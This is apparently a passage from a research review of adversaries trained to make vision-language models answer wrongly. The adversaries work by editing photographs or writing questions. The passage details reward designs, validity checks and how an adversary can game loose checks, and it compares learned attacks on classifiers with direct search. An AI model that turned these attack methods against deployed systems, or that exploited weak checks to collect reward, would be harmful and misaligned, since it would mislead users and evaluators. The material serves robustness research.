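Qwen-Image-Edit makes a picture by gradual denoising. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until only a picture is left. Bao and colleagues trained it with a method from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, which adapts GRPO to generators of this type. The partly denoised picture at stage t is a mixture,

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

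where x₀ is the finished picture, x₁ is pure noise, and t runs from 1 down to 0. A neural network estimates the direction from picture to noise, x₁ − x₀, and the generator moves the opposite way in small steps. Take a single number in the picture that starts at −0.4 as noise and should end at 0.8. The difference is −1.2, so with 40 equal steps the number rises by 0.03 at each one.

Once the starting noise is fixed, every step is deterministic, which causes two problems for GRPO. Its update needs the probability of each action, which takes a lot of computation for deterministic steps. GRPO also learns by comparing different attempts, and these would differ only in their starting noise.

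Liu and colleagues solve both problems by adding fresh random noise at each step. They correct the step so that the pictures at every stage have the same overall distribution as they would without the noise. Each step is now a random draw from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the instruction, the stage and the half-finished picture, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. The reward arrives only when the picture is complete.

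The generator makes a group of pictures from the same input, and each picture's advantage applies to all the random steps that led to it. The update moves the centre of each bell curve towards the drawn value if the picture did better than the group's average, and away from it if the picture did worse. Many of these draws did not affect the result, but their effects on the update tend to cancel out over many groups. The target receives only the finished picture, so the attack still has a single step as far as the target is concerned.

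Running dozens of steps for every attempt is slow, so Liu and colleagues used 10 steps during training and 40 afterwards. Bao and colleagues used 40 throughout, but with a faster variant that has a "window" of four steps. According to *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which applies the same technique to cleaning up speech recordings, the generator adds random noise only inside the window and the network learns only from those steps, which in AOT means one step in ten.

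There is good evidence that this kind of training can give a generator control over the objects in a picture. Liu and colleagues used it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and raised the model's score from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers and places. But when they trained a generator to match human preferences without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the variety of its pictures collapsed, which is also a risk for an adversary.

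### The reward for an edited photograph

AOT trains the adversary for three rounds, with 300 new pictures in each. For every edited picture, a program uses a similarity score called SSIM to compare the area inside each named object's box with the same area of the clean picture. If the score for any box is below 0.3, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the target answers the question twice, and the reward is 1 if both answers are wrong and 0.2 if at least one is right.

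These values are equivalent to a penalty for invalid edits. GRPO measures each reward relative to its group, so adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not affect training. Subtracting 0.2 from each and dividing by 0.8 turns 0, 0.2 and 1 into −0.25, 0 and 1, which matches the plain formula from the background section with λ = 0.25.

That is a mild penalty, close to the value at which the bold and cautious policies in the background section earn the same reward. Under AOT's reward they average 0.420 and 0.418, so training would barely favor one over the other. An adversary that returned every picture unchanged would earn 0.2 each time. To average more than that, a type of edit that is valid half the time has to fool the target in more than a quarter of the valid cases.

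### What a similarity of 0.3 allows

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is a standard way of comparing two versions of a picture. It was designed to match people's impression of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel difference does. For a small window of pixels, and leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula is

SSIM = [2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] × [2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)]

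Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two versions, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, which measure contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both versions. Identical windows score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Programs usually average the score over many overlapping windows.

The table gives approximate scores, worked out from the formula, for some changes inside a protected box. All of them would pass AOT's check.

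| Change inside the box | Approximate SSIM |
|---|---|
| Dim everything to 30% of its brightness | 0.30 |
| Add random noise with twice the standard deviation of the original detail | 0.33 |
| Replace two-thirds of the area with unrelated content | 0.33 |
| Recolour a flat blue surface red | 0.65 |
| Erase a thin object that touches a quarter of the windows | 0.75 |

The value for recolouring is an average over the red, green and blue channels. Software that converts pictures to grey before computing it would give about 0.94, because the two colours are similar in brightness.

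Whether such a change matters depends on the question. Turning a suitcase from blue to red changes the answer to a question about its colour but not to one about its position. Erasing a thin object is worse. A fishing rod that runs diagonally across its box covers little of the area, so an editor could remove it completely and the box would still score well above 0.3. A question about the rod's position would then have no answer.

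The threshold may have to be low. This kind of editor redraws the whole picture, and if a textured object moves by a few pixels, its SSIM can fall sharply even though a person would see no difference. A strict threshold would therefore reject many harmless edits. Bao and colleagues chose 0.3 after trials but do not report the results. They write that the check rejected "a notable fraction" of the adversary's edits but give no figure.

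*Encoded but Unused* (2026), a study of where VLM errors come from, takes the opposite approach, adding random noise inside the object's box and leaving the surroundings unchanged. The noise must be strong enough to weaken the visual evidence but not so strong that the right answer changes. Choosing that strength takes the same judgement as choosing an SSIM threshold, because no formula gives the point at which an object becomes unrecognisable.

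### The kinds of edit that emerged

The supervised training data contained only edits that added objects, but after reinforcement learning the adversary also made other kinds of edits. In one set of examples made from a single photograph, it changed a blue suitcase to red, removed a green bag, added a green tag, altered pixels in ways that are hard to see, and combined several changes in one picture. *To Deceive is to Teach?*, the study's project page by Bao, Wang and colleagues, lists the same five kinds.

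The reward doesn't favour additions, so it isn't surprising that training moved beyond them. Qwen-Image-Edit is a general-purpose editor, so it could presumably already remove and recolour objects before this training. The reinforcement learning probably taught it when such edits mislead the target, not how to make them.

Bao and colleagues do not count how often each kind occurred, so one kind may account for most of the successes. The main text lists imperceptible pixel changes among the strategies, but the appendix says the adversary consistently makes local changes to objects and textures "rather than relying on imperceptible global noise". Both descriptions could be true if the faint changes are rare or confined to small areas.

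The near-invisible edits are the hardest to interpret. They may exploit the same weakness as a classic adversarial example, or the target model's answers on some pictures may have been so unstable that any redrawing would have changed them. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could run the same pictures through the untrained editor with a harmless instruction and count how many answers change.

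### Hard cases for the validity rule

AOT's rule protects only the inside of the boxes. For example, the question might be how many bottles are on a table, with a recorded answer of two and a box around each bottle. If the adversary paints a third bottle in an empty part of the table, both boxes score close to 1 and the edit passes. A target that answers "three" is right, but the program compares its answer with the recorded "two" and gives the adversary the full reward. The reward doesn't include the checks on descriptions and duplicates that guard against this when the researchers build the supervised data.

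VStar's questions about position are less prone to this problem than counting questions would be. If a bicycle and a boat both stay recognisable inside their boxes, the bicycle is still to the left of the boat whatever changes elsewhere in the picture. The rule still fails if the adversary adds a second bicycle on the other side of the boat, because "left" and "right" are then both defensible answers. It is also less reliable for questions about depth, since a changed floor or shadow outside the boxes can make an object look nearer or farther away.

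Requiring two wrong answers is meant to exclude edits that succeed by chance, but it can hardly do so because the target runs at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable next word. Two runs on the same picture and question should therefore give the same answer, apart from occasional differences caused by hardware rounding. If the target gives the wrong answer a probability of 51% and the correct one 49%, it will answer wrongly both times, and the edit will look as reliable as one that raised the wrong answer's probability to nearly 100%.

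Ten runs with random sampling would reveal the difference, because about five of the answers would be "left". Bao and colleagues later use ten sampled runs to choose pictures for training the target, but not in the adversary's reward. Another approach is to vary the input. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tests each question with several altered versions of the image and several rewordings that keep its meaning. An answer counts as stable only if it stays the same under these changes, which should not affect it.

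Chance also affects which clean pictures are selected, because a model's lucky guesses count as correct answers for the adversary to overturn. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 73.68% of VStar's test questions about relative position correctly. If every question had two possible answers, and the model either knew the answer or guessed at random, it would know about 47% and guess another 26% correctly. More than a third of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. The real share may be smaller, since a model can have partial knowledge, but where the model did guess, an edit may only prompt a different guess.

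### No fooling rate and no human check

Bao and colleagues do not report how often their adversary fools the target in the main text, the appendix or the project page. Their results are the target's scores after training on the adversary's edits, and those scores can rise whether 10% or 60% of the edits fool it. The experiment therefore shows that a trained editor can find pictures that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets wrong, but it doesn't give a success rate to compare with the CLEVR results.

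They also do not report having people answer the questions about the edited pictures. For photographs this is the more serious gap, because people are the best available substitute for a scene graph. Without their answers, nobody can tell what share of the adversary's successes are real errors rather than edits that changed the correct answer.

*GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) does not use reinforcement learning, but it gives some idea of what such a check can find. It redraws photographs so that a VLM reports an object that is not there. In one example, the stem of a banana comes to look like the edge of a knife, and the VLM reports a knife. The researchers discarded any new picture in which an object detector found the object. They then asked people whether the object was there, and 89% of the responses were no.

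The other 11% came after the automatic filter, so even a check aimed at a single object leaves some doubtful pictures. Against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same target as in AOT, the method succeeded with 2,816 of 9,423 photographs, or 29.9%. If 11% of those successes were invalid, the rate would fall to about 26.6%. This correction is rough because the 11% is a share of responses, not pictures, and some people may have been mistaken. But it suggests that most of the failures in this study are real. The same can't be assumed for AOT, because its filter is looser and its adversary gains from every mistake the filter makes.

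### Other trained editors

One way around the problem is to ask a question whose answer the edit determines. *SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains an editor against a VLM that must decide whether a picture is real or fake. An edited photograph is fake and its source is real, so the right answer is certain however the editor changes the picture. The editor is a newer version of Qwen-Image-Edit. The target is Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers first train as a detector and then freeze during each of the adversary's rounds.

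This adversary has less freedom than the one in AOT. Its instructions come from public collections of editing requests, so it chooses how to carry out an edit but not what to change. A separate model scores how faithfully the result follows the instruction, from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 if this score is at least 0.7 and the target misjudges at least one picture in the pair. Otherwise it is 0.

Since the reward counts the pair as a whole, every faithful edit of a photograph earns 1 if the target already takes the untouched photograph for a fake. The researchers want this, because it steers the training data towards photographs that the target wrongly rejects. But it also makes the average reward overstate how often the edits themselves deceive the target.

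The researchers also trained the adversary without requiring it to follow instructions. It then passed the faithfulness check 9.6 percentage points less often, and its typical edit became 27% smaller. It fooled the target slightly more often, though the main article gives neither success rate. Small edits are hard to detect. Before it was trained as a detector, Qwen3.5-9B recognised 95.3% of the fully generated pictures in one test but only 44.8% of the photographs with local edits.

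In *EvolvedGRPO* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the policy is a language model that writes editing instructions, and a separate, frozen image editor such as Flux Kontext carries them out. The policy can also lengthen the question, for example by asking for the distance between the original answer and 5. The training data is mathematical and includes many diagrams, and a typical image instruction is to apply a wave filter to a geometric figure. Every image edit is supposed to leave the answer unchanged, and a judge model scores how well the new image preserves the content of the original.

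For a single image edit, and leaving aside a term for correct formatting, their reward rises with

similarity to the original / accuracy of the answering model

They use the logarithm of this ratio, which doesn't change how the edits rank. AOT gives no reward for an edit that fails its check, but here an adversary can earn more with a less valid edit if it makes the question hard enough. An edit with a similarity of 0.9 that leaves the model 50% accurate has a ratio of 1.8. One with a similarity of only 0.5 that lowers accuracy to 25% has a ratio of 2.0, so it earns a higher reward even though the judge is much less confident that the content is the same. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by filtering out unreliable instructions before the answering model trains on them. They also set a minimum for the accuracy used in the ratio. If they test each question eight times, lowering accuracy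 below one in eight earns no extra reward.

*MM-Zero* (2026) uses no photographs. A model learns to write code that draws a picture from a caption, and its reward depends on a frozen VLM's answers to questions about the picture. The aim is to make training material of suitable difficulty, not to cause as many errors as possible. A picture is used in the VLM's own training only if the VLM answers its easy questions correctly more than half the time and its hard questions correctly between 27% and 75% of the time.

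Some edits are meant to change the correct answer. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes a way to do this for multiple-choice questions about images without training an adversary. A VLM picks one of the wrong options and writes an instruction for a single local edit that would make it true. It must reject any option that would leave two plausible answers. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 questions, or 86.6%. A rule like AOT's could not check these pictures, because the object in the question has to change. Someone still has to check that the edit matches the instruction, but that is a narrower task than checking that nothing relevant changed anywhere in the picture. *VICO* (2026), a system for training VLMs on edited images, limits its edits to structures that a program can check, on the grounds that unrestricted generation can change the answer or make it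 ambiguous.

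## Comparisons of learned policies with direct search

A direct search needs no trained policy. It works on one image at a time, trying edits and keeping those that help. An adversary takes many queries to train before it produces anything useful, so training is worthwhile only if the learned policy finds failures that a direct search would miss, or finds the same failures with fewer queries.

The most direct comparisons come from image classification. The closest equivalent in VQA compares reinforcement learning with expert iteration for training adversaries that write questions. Expert iteration repeatedly trains a model on its own successful attempts.

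### What carries over from classifiers to VQA

A VLM that returns only a written answer lacks the gradual signal that a classifier's probabilities provide. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* that most attacks on multimodal models deal with classification, where these probabilities are easy to get.

An attacker could estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times with random sampling. Reliably detecting that an edit has lowered the probability from 0.60 to 0.59 takes about 19,000 answers for each version of the picture, while a classifier returns the probability in one query. At temperature 0, repeating the question gives no new information. Some VLMs return the probabilities of the words in their answers, which provides most of this finer information when the answer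 is a single word.

The query counts below therefore don't apply to VQA. Losing access to scores probably hurts a direct search more than it hurts a policy. When the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, a search on one picture can't tell whether it is making progress until an edit works, which ends the search. A policy can still learn from its occasional successes on other pictures.

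An attack may succeed because training improved its search or because its designers gave it a good set of edits to choose from. Some of the classifier studies separated these effects by running trained and untrained attacks with the same set of edits, which shows how much the training added. The same comparison can be used for attacks on vision-language models.

### Learning which pixels to change

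Domico and colleagues published a first version of their study in March 2025 and later revised it for the Findings track of CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. Both versions attack classifiers of CIFAR-10 pictures and define two attacks. RL Max Loss tries to lower the target's confidence as far as possible within a fixed limit on distortion. RL Min Norm has no fixed limit but pays for distortion in its reward. For a step from picture xₜ to picture xₜ₊₁, the rewards are

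RL Max Loss: f(xₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁)

RL Min Norm: c × [f(xₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁)] + [d(xₜ) − d(xₜ₊₁)]

Here f is the target's confidence in the true label. The first version measures it as the true label's lead over the next most likely label, and the revised version uses the logarithm of the true label's probability. The distortion d is the L2 norm of the changes made to the image so far, and c weights a fall in confidence against added distortion. With c = 1, a step that lowers f by 0.03 and adds 0.01 to the distortion scores 0.02. A step that lowers f by 0.005 for the same added distortion scores −0.005, so the attack discards it.

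RL Max Loss also discards any step that doesn't lower the target's confidence. An untrained policy, which proposes changes at random, therefore already works as a random search. Training with PPO only improves the proposals. Each proposal uses one query, even if the attack discards it.

In the first version, the target was a single ResNet50 network that labelled 95.67% of test pictures correctly, and each step changed three colour values by at most 0.01. The researchers trained each attack for 5,000 episodes, one picture per episode, and repeated the training ten times. After training, RL Max Loss fooled the target on 75.0% of pictures, up from 59.1%, and RL Min Norm on 86.6%, up from 60.7%. The median number of queries per success fell from 1,001 to 554 for RL Max Loss and from 961 to 608 for RL Min Norm.

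The gain carried over to held-out pictures. Trained RL Max Loss policies succeeded on 75% of the pictures available in training and 75% of the held-out ones. Trained RL Min Norm policies succeeded on 87% of the pictures available in training and 85% of the held-out ones.

The revised version adds two target models, VGG16 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and allows larger steps. Its gains from training, given in the background section, are smaller than the 19.4% rise in success and 53.2% fall in queries reported in the first version. With larger steps, even a random policy may need fewer queries, so training would have fewer to eliminate, but the two versions differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the smaller savings.

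### The comparison with Square Attack

An untrained version of the same attack is fairly easy to beat, and Square Attack is a stronger baseline. It is a random search that changes the colour of square patches at random positions and keeps each change that increases the target's error. Like the two learned attacks, it uses the target's scores, but it needs no training.

In the revised version's main result, RL Min Norm had 17% more success with 31% fewer queries. But it also changed the images more, with an average distortion of 0.42 against 0.30 for the competing attack. Larger changes are usually more likely to fool a classifier, so the extra distortion may explain part of the advantage. At equal distortion, the results against Square Attack are mixed.

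The first version's figures show a similar trade-off. After training, the policies succeeded more often than Square Attack, which does not learn, but needed slightly more queries per success. Over a run of 5,000 pictures, Square Attack succeeded on 69.1% with a median of 784 queries. The learned attacks went from 65.6% and 1,279 queries in their first 100 episodes to 82.2% and 831 queries in their last 100. By then, distortion was about the same, at 0.411 against 0.425.

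The revised comparison also includes HopSkipJump, which uses only the target's label and so works under conditions closer to VQA. Such attacks start from an image that already fools the target and shrink the change step by step, using the label to check that the image still fools it. An adversary in VQA could similarly start with a drastic edit and undo parts of it, although a drastic edit may also change the correct answer.

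### Earlier policies for patches and noise

In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) trained policies to paste small textured squares onto photographs. They first built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each patch, the policy picks a texture, the part of it to cut out, and where to paste it. It makes these choices in sequence, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

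For an attack that accepts any wrong label, the reward is ln(1 − y), where y is the probability that the target model gives to the true label. If a patch lowers y from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward rises from −2.30 to −0.69, even if the predicted label stays the same.

Up to eight patches, each covering 2% of the picture, reduced a ResNet50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%. On average, the patches covered 3.1% of the picture and an attack took 983 queries. An older random search with plain grey patches reduced accuracy to a similar level but covered 18% of the picture and used all 10,000 permitted queries.

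That comparison mixes the two effects because the older search had no textures. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues tested the random search with the same texture dictionary. The table shows this test alongside the first version of the CIFAR-10 study. "Untrained" means random proposals in the CIFAR-10 study and random sampling in the patch study. Query counts are medians over successful attacks in the CIFAR-10 study and averages in the patch study.

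| Attack | Success, untrained | Success, trained | Queries, untrained | Queries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domico and colleagues, RL Max Loss | 59.1% | 75.0% | 1,001 | 554 |
| Domico and colleagues, RL Min Norm | 60.7% | 86.6% | 961 | 608 |
| Yang and colleagues, any wrong label | 98.9% | 99.7% | 3,523 | 1,137 |
| Yang and colleagues, one chosen wrong label | 99.8% | 99.7% | 14,345 | 8,643 |

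Training reduced the number of queries in every row, by 37% to 68%. It hardly changed which pictures the patch attack could break, because random sampling with textures also broke nearly all of them. Textures made a larger difference to the patch attack's success. When the attack had to produce one chosen wrong label, random search succeeded on 23.2% of pictures with grey patches and 99.8% with textures. In the CIFAR-10 study, training raised the success rate, but the attacks stop after a set number of steps, and some of the failed random runs might have succeeded with more. Neither study shows that reinforcement learning finds failures that a longer search of the same edits would miss.

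In PatchAttack, Yang and colleagues use reinforcement learning as a search method. They train new policies for every photograph and then discard them, so their query counts include the training. A later random search designed for patches got better results than PatchAttack without training a policy, which suggests that well-chosen random proposals can make up for a lack of learning.

*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy that can undo its earlier changes. The attack divides the image into squares of 2 × 2 pixels and estimates how much adding or removing noise in each one would affect the probability of the true label. The policy then chooses a number N, up to 8. The attack adds noise to the N + 1 squares where it should help most and removes it from the N squares where it helps least. Because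 the attack can undo poor changes, it has less need to plan several steps ahead.

In one reinforcement-learning attack, the reward is the shift in probability away from the true label divided by the distortion added. The researchers trained it on 80% of a standard set of validation images and tested it on the rest. On ImageNet, it fooled a ResNet-50 every time, with an average of 169 queries, while Square Attack needed 401. That is 58% fewer queries, although the abstract gives the improvement as 42%, which is the ratio of 169 to 401. Against VGG-16, it needed 98 queries, fewer than Square Attack's 142 but more than CG-Attack's 77. CG-Attack uses other models trained beforehand.

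These counts are hard to interpret. A 224 × 224 pixel image contains 12,544 squares of 2 × 2 pixels, so testing each one with a separate query would take 12,544 queries in the first step alone. The average of 169 evidently doesn't count these tests individually. Square Attack runs no such tests, so its count doesn't omit any. The 169 also excludes every query made during training. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, by Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, extends the method to attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label and to other kinds of distortion.

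The comparison table in the 2023 study also gives a rough idea of how much access to the model's scores helps an attack. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, has an average distortion of 11.76 after 1,000 queries, while Square Attack, which uses scores, has a distortion of 5 after 401.

### Searching over editing instructions

An attacker can also search over written editing instructions instead of pixels. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, do this without training anything. In each round, a multimodal language model looks at the photograph and writes three instructions, one each for a new background, different weather, and a different material or colour. An image editor carries them out, and the target classifier scores the three results.

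The language model then receives its earlier instructions with their scores and writes more specific versions of the best one. A second procedure combines instructions, for example by adding fog to a picture of a bus with a wooden surface, and keeps a combination only if it brings the target closer to an error. The language model's weights never change, so everything it learns about the target is in the list of earlier attempts, and it starts over with each photograph.

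With at most 100 queries per photograph, the search fooled ResNet-50 on 94.1% of photographs and averaged 9.1 queries when it succeeded. On MambaVision, the hardest of eight targets, it succeeded on 77.9% and averaged 14.5 queries. MCGAttack, the best competing attack on ResNet-50, succeeded on 82.6% but averaged only 4.2 queries.

But those averages leave out the failed attempts. On ResNet-50, if every failure used all 100 queries, the instruction search would average about 14 queries per photograph and MCGAttack about 21, which reverses their order. On MambaVision, the instruction search would average 33.

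Song and colleagues don't compare their search with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Three of the four competing attacks train beforehand on other classifiers or on examples of earlier attacks, and the fourth adapts a pre-trained image generator. These attacks also make small pixel changes, while the instruction search can replace the whole background, which could explain much of its higher success rate. As with the textures in PatchAttack, the kinds of edits an attack can make may matter more than how it searches through them.

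Larger edits also need a stricter validity check. The language model that writes the instructions also checks whether the main object is still there and whether the edit looks plausible. If an instruction names another ImageNet category, the researchers don't count a prediction of that category as a success. These rules suit a classifier that names one object. In VQA, the check would also have to depend on the question, since changing the weather could change the correct answer to "Is it raining?"

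Instructions found by search can also be reused, which gives search some of the advantages of a policy. Song and colleagues took the instructions that had worked against the classifier Swin and applied them to 21,500 new photographs from the same categories, with no further search. Swin mislabelled 36.7% of the edited pictures, compared with 89.3% when each picture had its own search. The 36.7% is somewhat inflated because it includes photographs that Swin would have mislabelled unedited.

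### Attacks that never query the target

Other attacks avoid querying the target by working on a substitute model. Ramesh Babu and colleagues train a substitute so that its joint representation of a picture and a question is close to its representation of the correct answer. They then use the substitute's gradients to change both the pixels and the wording so that the two representations move apart. Each colour value may change by at most 8/255 of its range. They test the altered inputs on several VLMs, including InstructBLIP, without using feedback from those models, and report that the attack beats earlier ones. Changing the wording needs its own validity check, and the only one here is a score for how similar the new question is in meaning to the original.

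Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) described an earlier method in *Boosting Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Patches with Visual Relations*. Their substitute is a model that estimates a scene graph from a photograph, whereas CLEVR provides exact records. The graph contains objects and relations such as "on" or "has". The researchers used gradients to design an 80 × 80 pixel patch that makes the model less certain of both. They trained the patch at random positions on 5,000 photographs so that a single patch would work on any picture, then pasted it onto test images for the VLM OFA.

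The attack uses no queries, but its measured effect on OFA was small. On image captioning, CIDEr, a standard quality score, fell from 146.5 to 138.6, or about 5%, and an older attack lowered it slightly more. For VQA, Ma and colleagues show an example of a misled answer but give no accuracy, so the study does not establish how often the patch causes wrong answers.

### When training pays off

Suppose that training takes T queries, that a direct search needs s queries per picture, and that the trained policy needs p. The policy has paid for its training after

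N = T / (s − p)

pictures. Both s and p should include the queries spent on pictures where the attack fails, and the two methods should succeed about equally often. Otherwise the fairer measure is queries per failure found.

A hypothetical VQA adversary trains on 2,000 photographs, with eight edits to each, and makes ten passes through the set, so training takes T = 2,000 × 8 × 10 = 160,000 queries. If a search needs 50 queries per new photograph and the trained policy needs 10, the policy saves 40 per photograph, and the two methods' totals are equal after 4,000 photographs, at 200,000 queries each. Testing 1,000 photographs would take 50,000 queries with the search and 170,000 with the policy, including training. Testing 20,000 would take 1,000,000 with the search and 360,000 with the policy.

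The result depends heavily on how good the search is. If a better search needs only 15 queries, the saving falls to 5 queries per photograph and the break-even point rises to 32,000 photographs. If it needs 10 or fewer, the policy never breaks even. Comparing the policy with a weak search can therefore make training look much more worthwhile than it is.

Figures from the first version of the CIFAR-10 study give a rough estimate of how many successful attacks it takes to offset the queries used in training. At about 1,000 queries per episode, 5,000 episodes of training use about five million queries. A trained RL Max Loss policy needs 447 fewer queries per success than an untrained one, so it would offset its training queries after about 11,000 successful attacks. It would never offset them relative to Square Attack, because the two learned attacks still needed slightly more queries per success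 at the end of training. The benefit of training in that comparison was a higher success rate.

This calculation counts the queries used in training but leaves out the failures found during training. A researcher who only wants the failures in a fixed set of pictures can train on that set and keep everything the adversary finds, as in the CLEVR game. The right comparison is then between the total number of failures each method finds with the same number of queries.

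Domico and colleagues suggest another way to reduce T, which is to train the policy on a substitute for the target. Queries to the real target then begin only with the attack. Training still requires computation, and the policy may work less well on the real target. This approach could save an attacker many queries, which matters when the target belongs to a company that charges per query or blocks suspicious users. Researchers who run the target on their own computers have less reason to count queries and more reason to count computing time.

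Ranking methods by computing time can give a different order than ranking them by queries. Song and colleagues measured about 26 seconds per picture for their search, with no preparation. MCGAttack took more than 19 hours to prepare and then 1,052 seconds per picture, so it was slower however many pictures were attacked, even though its successful attacks on ResNet-50 used fewer queries. With photographs, producing the edited picture may well take longer than getting the target's answer, and an adversary that needs fewer attempts then saves time on both steps.

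The researchers may also have to repeat some or all of the training if the old policy no longer works on a new version of the target. In the invented example, a policy that needs full retraining after every 3,000 photographs would never reach its break-even point of 4,000.

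## Experiments with adversaries that write the question

An adversary can also leave the photograph unchanged and write the question. The evidence for the right answer then stays intact, and each attempt takes less compute because no generator has to produce an image. But a new question has no recorded answer, so a judge must decide whether the question is fair, meaning that the picture gives it one clear answer, and then whether the target's reply is right.

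### A questioner, an answerer and a verifier

Jain and colleagues use three models. The questioner is the adversary, a Qwen2.5-VL model with three or seven billion weights. The answerer is the frozen target. The verifier is Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking, a larger VLM that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The pictures are 1,000 photographs chosen at random from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

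The questioner writes several questions in sequence for each photograph, two in the main experiment. It can take the first question into account when writing the second, so the second is less likely to repeat the first.

The verifier accepts a question only if it is grammatical, stands alone and is "non-compositional", requires the picture, and has an unambiguous answer. If the question passes, the verifier judges whether the target's reply is correct by comparing it with the picture.

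In the notation of the background section, the reward is

R = s × D × V × F − λ(1 − V)

Here s is a scaling factor and D measures how new the question is:

D = (1 − m) + 1 / (1 + n)

The program stores the questions that have already fooled the target. The number m is the similarity in meaning between the new question and the closest stored question about the same photograph. The number n is how many stored questions, across all photographs, begin with the same two words as the new question.

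Suppose that "How many cups are on the table?" has a similarity of 0.8 to a stored question, and that 99 stored questions begin with "How many". Then D is 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21. "Which cup is nearest the kettle?" might have a similarity of 0.5 and share its first two words with four stored questions, so its D would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If both fool the target, the reward for the second is more than three times as large. Although the target is frozen, the reward for any one type of question shrinks as the store fills up, which pushes the questioner to keep generating new types.

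It isn't clear how strictly the verifier applies the second condition. One question that Jain and colleagues present as a success asks for the traffic light immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. That question looks compositional, and compass directions in a photograph are ambiguous. By their count, even the untrained questioner's questions need about three skills each. If "non-compositional" excluded every question that combines skills, few would pass, so in practice the rule may exclude only separate questions joined into one.

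### Reinforcement learning and expert iteration

Jain and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with four other ways of producing questions. In the zero-shot method, they prompt the questioner without training it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the questioner on questions from seven existing collections that probe VLMs' weaknesses. ConMe is an earlier method that prompts a model to write harder questions after showing it the target's first replies.

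Expert iteration comes closest to reinforcement learning. In each of five rounds, the questioner writes questions, the same verifier picks out the valid questions that fooled the target, and the questioner trains on them. The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Method | Valid questions | Fooling rate among valid questions | Valid and fooled the target, share of all questions |
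|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.7% | 32.2% | 27.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.9% | 37.0% | 31.0% |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 33.9% |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 30.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 39.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 44.0% |

ConMe has the highest fooling rate of the methods without reinforcement learning, but almost a quarter of its questions are invalid. Expert iteration therefore finds more usable failures per question written.

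Expert iteration trains only on questions that fooled the model, whereas GRPO also learns from those that did not. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the fooling rate rises with the number of questions asked under both methods, but more steeply under GRPO.

The table probably understates how much better reinforcement learning is than expert iteration at finding failures, regardless of variety. Expert iteration keeps every valid question that fools the target, however repetitive, while reinforcement learning's diversity terms sacrifice some successes for variety. Without those terms, reinforcement learning reached the 66.7% reported in the background section, and its questions began in about as few different ways as those from expert iteration. The fairer comparison is therefore 66.7% against 38.4%.

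Jain and colleagues repeated the training with two questioners and three targets. These are the fooling rates:

| Questioner | Target | Expert iteration | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 38.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.7% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.5% | 54.3% |
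| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8% | 39.0% |

Reinforcement learning does better in all six pairings, by 6 to 23 percentage points. Jain and colleagues write that its lead grows with target size, but with the smaller questioner the lead is smallest against the largest target.

These rates are a poor way to rank the targets, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks more robust than Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the smaller questioner and less robust with the larger one. Under reinforcement learning, each questioner did best against the target that began with the same weights. A model may be especially good at finding its own weak points, though two cases are too few to tell.

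The skill counts are even less stable. Jain and colleagues use language models to label the skills each question requires and to group the labels. Their main results list 131 skills for reinforcement learning and 87 for zero-shot questions, with 36 tested only by the reinforcement-learning methods. A second conclusion at the end of the paper, apparently left over from an earlier draft, gives 126, 109 and 11. The background section also uses the earlier count of 126, with the same fooling rate of 47.58%. The relabelling evidently changed the counts, so they depend heavily on how the models separate one skill from another.

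### How far to trust the judge

The questioner is trained to satisfy the verifier, so the verifier's ratings of the final questions would be biased. Jain and colleagues therefore use Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, to compute the rates in both tables. They also compared its verdicts with those of five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per example. Gemini's verdicts matched the workers' on 80% of the 2,000 questions checked for validity and 75% of the 1,200 cases checked for target failure.

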